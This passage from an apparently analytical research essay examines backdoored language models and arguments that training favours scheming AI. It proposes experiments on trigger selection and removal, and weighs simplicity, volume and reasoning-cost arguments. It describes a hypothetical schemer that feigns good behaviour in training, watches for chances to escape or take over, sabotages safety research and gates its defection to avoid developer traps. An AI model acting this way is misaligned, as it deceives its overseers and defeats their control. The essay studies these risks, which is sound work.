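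Removal tests would need more than one method and more than one training set-up. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning cleared the same type of backdoor from all 11 networks trained in one set-up, but from only 1 of 8 in another. Seven of the eight removal methods they tested also lowered the accuracy of clean twins, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, so the clean twins here should go through every removal procedure. Parameter counts also need to be compared at more than one share of trainable parameters, because a difference that is clear at one share could be missed at another. Kane and colleagues found that the share that best separated models with hidden behaviours from their controls was 3% to 10% for most behaviours, but 10% to 50% for one of them.

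In the decisive part, researchers would train new models on data in which every poisoned example satisfies two triggers and every clean example satisfies neither. Either trigger would fit the data perfectly, so researchers would test each model on inputs that satisfy only one of them to find out which it had learned. Five triggers give ten such pairs. Further runs would train models on triggered inputs only, which the conditional and always-on policies fit equally well. The researchers should publish each measure's predictions before they run any of these experiments.

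Parameter counts would gain support if the trigger with the smaller circuit usually won and the order of circuit sizes stayed the same in wider adapters. The norm measure predicts that the policy with the lower loss at a matched norm will win, including the always-on policy in the triggered-only runs whenever it has that advantage. Description length, under the code above, predicts that parity will beat the ordinary three-field trigger. If parity consistently lost, that code would be a poor guide to what gradient descent selects.

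The LLC predicts that the winner will have the lower value even when its description is longer. The heuristic also relates the LLC to the dose, which allows a more exact test. With the other terms fixed at their values in the 64-bit example, doubling the LLC from 28.5 to 57 should raise the dose from about 140 to about 330. If the dose stayed the same, that would be evidence against the heuristic, though not against the LLC as a measure of precision.

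If the trigger with the smaller dose on its own also won most ties, and no measure of specification predicted the winners as well, the order in which training finds policies would explain which trigger wins. Changing the learning rate would further test this explanation, because it can change the dose without changing the policy.

The clean-loss penalty can't predict the winner of a tie, so it needs a separate test, in which all the models are trained further on clean data. Backdoors with larger penalties should then fade more, relative to a harmless skill taught with the same number of examples. Ease of removal would count as a property of the policy only if the five triggers came out in the same order under both pruning and fine-tuning, in more than one training set-up.

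## What the measures say about arguments that scheming is simple

A schemer can earn as much reward in training as a model that sincerely wants to do what training rewards. The choice between them is a tie of the kind that a useful measure of cost would have to predict. According to one well-known argument, training tends to break this tie in favour of schemers because their goals can be simpler. The argument, which Carlsmith examines in detail, needs three premises:

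1. Among models that earn the same reward, training favours simpler ones.
2. Many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training for instrumental reasons, that is, as a step towards something else.
3. Training can therefore find a scheming goal that is simpler than the goal of any equally successful model that doesn't scheme.

For example, a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the next century has a reason to behave well now if that helps it gain power later. So does a model with almost any other long-term goal. A model that doesn't scheme needs a more specific goal, such as getting reward or the goal its developers intended. The counting argument, which Carlsmith treats separately, relies on the number of scheming goals, whereas the simplicity argument relies on how simple the simplest of them is.

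### Which kind of simplicity training might favour

The argument's best-known version comes from Evan Hubinger, who also led *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by how long it would be if written as a program in a language such as Python. Of the measures, description length is the closest to this. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses to encode the algorithm, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. A simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other uses, which could raise reward.

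That reason holds only if parameters are scarce, and the coarse benchmark comparisons of poisoned and clean language models showed little evidence that they are.

Training might also favour simple functions regardless of reward. Carlsmith cites evidence that networks with random weights compute simple functions more often than complicated ones, where a function counts as simple if a list of its outputs compresses well. If training resembles Bayesian sampling, it keeps this preference among the networks that fit the data. Volume is the natural measure for this argument. Scherlis and Belrose call a weaker version the volume hypothesis. It holds that the architecture gives simple functions more volume, and that which low-loss solution the optimiser reaches depends on volume.

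A large volume doesn't make a network a likely result of training if the optimiser can't reach it. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. It derives a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which nearby regions the optimiser can reach. In the 64-bit example, the benign and conditional networks fit clean data equally well, but no gradient leads from one to the other.

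Volume also provides a check on the second premise. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the region around one network, while the counting argument concerns the total volume of all schemers. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰ scheming goals, each with its own region of weight space, and a single region for the benign policy. The schemers' advantage is then ln(2⁵⁰) ≈ 35 nats. At a tolerance of 0.001 nats, each extra unit of LLC reduces a region's log-volume by about 6.9 nats. Other things being equal, the advantage would therefore disappear if the schemers' LLC were about 5 units higher than the benign policy's. Nobody has measured whether scheming would raise or lower the LLC, and the gate in the 64-bit example can lower it.

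### The objection to program length

In an online debate over the counting argument, critics objected that program length is a poor guide to what neural networks learn. The theory of shortest programs concerns idealised computers with unlimited running time. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and gradient descent finds its weights in small steps. A policy with a short program may be hard for gradient descent to find in such a network, as the parity trigger probably would be.

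The critics also pointed out that the same kind of counting makes a false prediction about addition. If a network is trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems, nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the others wrong. A simple count therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice networks learn to add.

Defenders of counting replied that we should count programs or weight settings rather than functions. If we fill a computer's memory with random bits, a program that needs k bits appears at the start with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so short programs get most of the probability. Addition has a short program, but a table of arbitrary answers to the remaining problems would need a very long one. Counting this way correctly predicts that the network will generalise. Defenders therefore value the formalism because it helps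 them catch mistakes about what to count.

But a correct prediction about addition doesn't establish that the ranking holds for networks in other cases. The critics cited a bias that researchers have found in networks themselves towards functions whose outputs change slowly with the input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. The weight norm gives their argument some support, since the sharp gate in the 64-bit example needs about 23 times the squared norm of the graded policy. However, a cue that is subtle in the text may greatly change the network's internal features, and then a small change in weights could be enough for the network to act on it.

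A deeper problem is that "simple" may just mean "likely". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that we can turn any probability distribution into a simplicity measure by giving likelier items shorter codes. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) applies a similar idea to volume in weight space. If random weights fit the data with probability P, a sender can describe a typical solution with a random seed and the number of draws needed to reach it, which takes about log₂(1/P) bits. Solutions that take up more volume therefore have shorter descriptions, whatever they compute.

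Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and suspects that it accounts for the Levin bound, a theorem often cited in support of the first premise. The theorem limits the probability that random weights compute a given function, and the limit halves with each extra bit in the function's shortest program. A similar bound seems to hold for any distribution over weights, so we may learn little from it about the distribution that networks start from. The experiments with compressed outputs are more informative because they fix the measure of simplicity independently. One used small networks with binary inputs and a single binary output, which are very different from a model that reasons about its own training.

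The success of deep learning doesn't supply the missing evidence for the first premise either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, which depends on how we encode it. Each curve sin(αx), for example, has a single parameter, but for any number of points, the class of such curves can separate some set of that size into two groups in every possible way. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that every predictor has a bias towards some kind of simplicity, so identifying a network's bias is only a starting point for explaining why it generalises. The first premise therefore needs direct evidence about what training selects, and no measure yet provides much.

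### How much a simpler goal could save

Even if training favours simplicity, the third premise may give schemers only a tiny advantage. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on this advantage for a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of the parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes no more than about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most one millionth of the network's parameters.

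The real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward to fake good behaviour. The relevant measure is the conditional description length of the goal, given everything the model already represents. Carlsmith imagines the goal as a pointer to an existing concept. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average, so a schemer with an extremely short pointer would save about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the network.

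A gate could use up the whole saving. If the schemer stores a rule such as "defect when nobody can stop me", that rule also needs a pointer, which could take up to 50 bits by the same estimate. The schemer avoids storing a rule only if it uses its goal and its knowledge of the world to work out when to defect. The whole network matters here, but simplicity arguments about scheming usually consider the goal in isolation, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes.

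We can compare these savings with the clean-loss penalty by supposing that training trades bits against loss as a two-part code does. Fifty bits then equal about 35 nats of total loss over the training run, and a million parameters at 16 bits each equal about 11 million nats. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model trains on 20 trillion tokens, so a penalty of less than one millionth of a nat per token would outweigh even the larger saving. The tradeoff may differ under gradient descent, but even a slight loss of ordinary performance from scheming could easily matter more than the simplicity of its goal.

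Strong selection for simple goals would also have odd consequences. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if hydrogen never came up, which Carlsmith doubts. Goals that are prominent in training may be simpler to adopt, but that would also favour the intended goal and the goal of getting reward. A schemer that expected training to keep simplifying its goal would have less reason to cooperate with training, since cooperating would not protect the goal.

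### The extra reasoning that scheming takes

A schemer has to do more reasoning than a model that aims only to do well in training. Carlsmith describes three kinds. The schemer has to work out that behaving well now serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over. If it also does damage before then, for instance by sabotaging safety research, it has to avoid getting caught.

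Carlsmith compares the first of these with the saving from a simpler goal. In a network that can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, ten steps spent deciding to behave well use 0.1% of the available computation. The generous estimate of the saving from a simpler goal was 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore thinks the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal, but warns that both effects could be too small to influence training. The comparison also depends on the model's design. A model that could store its decision would not have to repeat the ten steps on every input, and one that ran them in parallel with the task would lose less time.

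None of the measures compared earlier includes running time. The clean-loss penalty comes closest, because time used for scheming can leave less for the task and so raise the loss. This doesn't happen in the 64-bit example, because a single unit computes the gate and the payload in one step whether or not the trigger is present.

Some researchers have argued that a prior favouring both speed and simplicity would work against deception. One version of the argument compares three designs for a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal:

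| Design | Stored in the weights | Worked out on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | The training goal | Nothing extra |
| Schemer that derives its behaviour | A very simple goal of its own | Why it should behave well, and what training rewards |
| Schemer with a stored gate | Both goals and a test for having left training | Whether the test is met |

The schemer with a stored gate is longer and slower than the honest model, because it contains everything in the honest model and more. The schemer that derives its behaviour may be shorter than the honest model, but it is slower. The honest design therefore has the advantage if storing the training goal takes fewer resources than working it out again every time, and the 50-bit estimate suggests that storing it takes very few.

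The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody knows how to weigh bits against time. Many networks use the same number of layers on every input, so training doesn't directly reward finishing sooner. Developers can limit how long a model reasons, but an extreme preference for speed would favour a table of memorised answers, which doesn't generalise. The comparison also assumes that the goal is a separate part that we can swap without changing the rest of the model. If goals instead consist of many habits and rules of thumb, the three designs may not describe any real network.

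Extra reasoning also affects whether a schemer would last. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a schemer that never has to do anything in training except earn reward might lose its other tendencies through disuse and end up wanting only reward. Without weight decay, the silent 64-bit gate would not erode in this way, but training can change a schemer's reasoning because that reasoning runs during training. Training could also strengthen the reasoning, since it produces the good behaviour that training rewards. Tests that remove planted triggers can't show which effect would be larger.

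### From planted triggers to scheming

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) draws an analogy between backdoors and scheming in which training corresponds to the attacker. In a talk on this work, ARC's Jacob Hilton described the attacker as a worst-case assumption about the training process. This assumption helps researchers study defences but not estimate how likely scheming is, because a real attacker chooses the backdoor deliberately.

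The analogy has limits even for defences. In ARC's formal game, a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably recognise the trigger when it appears if and only if ε, the tolerance for disagreement on ordinary inputs, is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters. This condition seems easy to meet. If a model with a trillion parameters were trained on 20 trillion examples and misbehaved on one ordinary input in a trillion, it would misbehave about 20 times during training, which would give training a chance to correct it.

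The defender wins by training several new models on the suspect model's answers and taking their majority answer. The game picks its trigger at random, so the training examples are unlikely to include it, and the new models don't learn the payload. But a schemer's trigger comes from its own reasoning, which new models might also learn. ARC also worries that methods that push models towards more "normal" functions could favour deception if planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives.

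Scheming is harder to learn than a backdoor because the training data contains no poisoned examples. Without triggered examples, no saving in encoding the data offsets the extra bits that a two-part code needs to describe the conditional policy, and the saving in loss in the LLC heuristic for the dose is zero. A gate for scheming would therefore have to come from something that training rewards. The schemer's motive could be such a thing, because it leads to good behaviour in training, even though training doesn't reward the eventual betrayal.

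Reusing existing knowledge makes the gate shorter. A backdoor's trigger is often an arbitrary string, which the weights have to specify, while a schemer could use concepts it already has, such as "training" and "oversight". But developers can set traps for a schemer, and the accuracy needed to avoid them makes the gate longer again, which isn't a problem for a backdoor triggered by three Latin words. Suppose that one apparent opportunity in 1,000 is real, and that the gate fires on 99% of the real ones and 1% of the traps. About ten out of every eleven times it fired, it would be firing on a trap. Carlsmith compares the schemer's position to that of someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep staging fake opportunities.

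The payload should also be harder to learn, unless the model can already plan. The doses needed for hidden tool calls and downloaded scripts suggest that less familiar payloads take more training. A capable agent may have already learned to plan from ordinary tasks, and scheming would then add little to its description. Planning still takes time, and sabotage during training takes more time than waiting for a single opportunity.

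The largest uncertainty is whether a schemer has a gate. If it does, the medical-advice result counts somewhat against scheming, because plain fine-tuning produced a policy without a gate when one with a gate also fitted the data. But a schemer could pursue the same goal everywhere, behaving well when that helps and defecting when it doesn't. Its behaviour would then be conditional without its weights storing a separate condition. In that case, the measured size of a backdoor's gate would overstate what the weights have to store and leave out the time the model spends deciding what to do.
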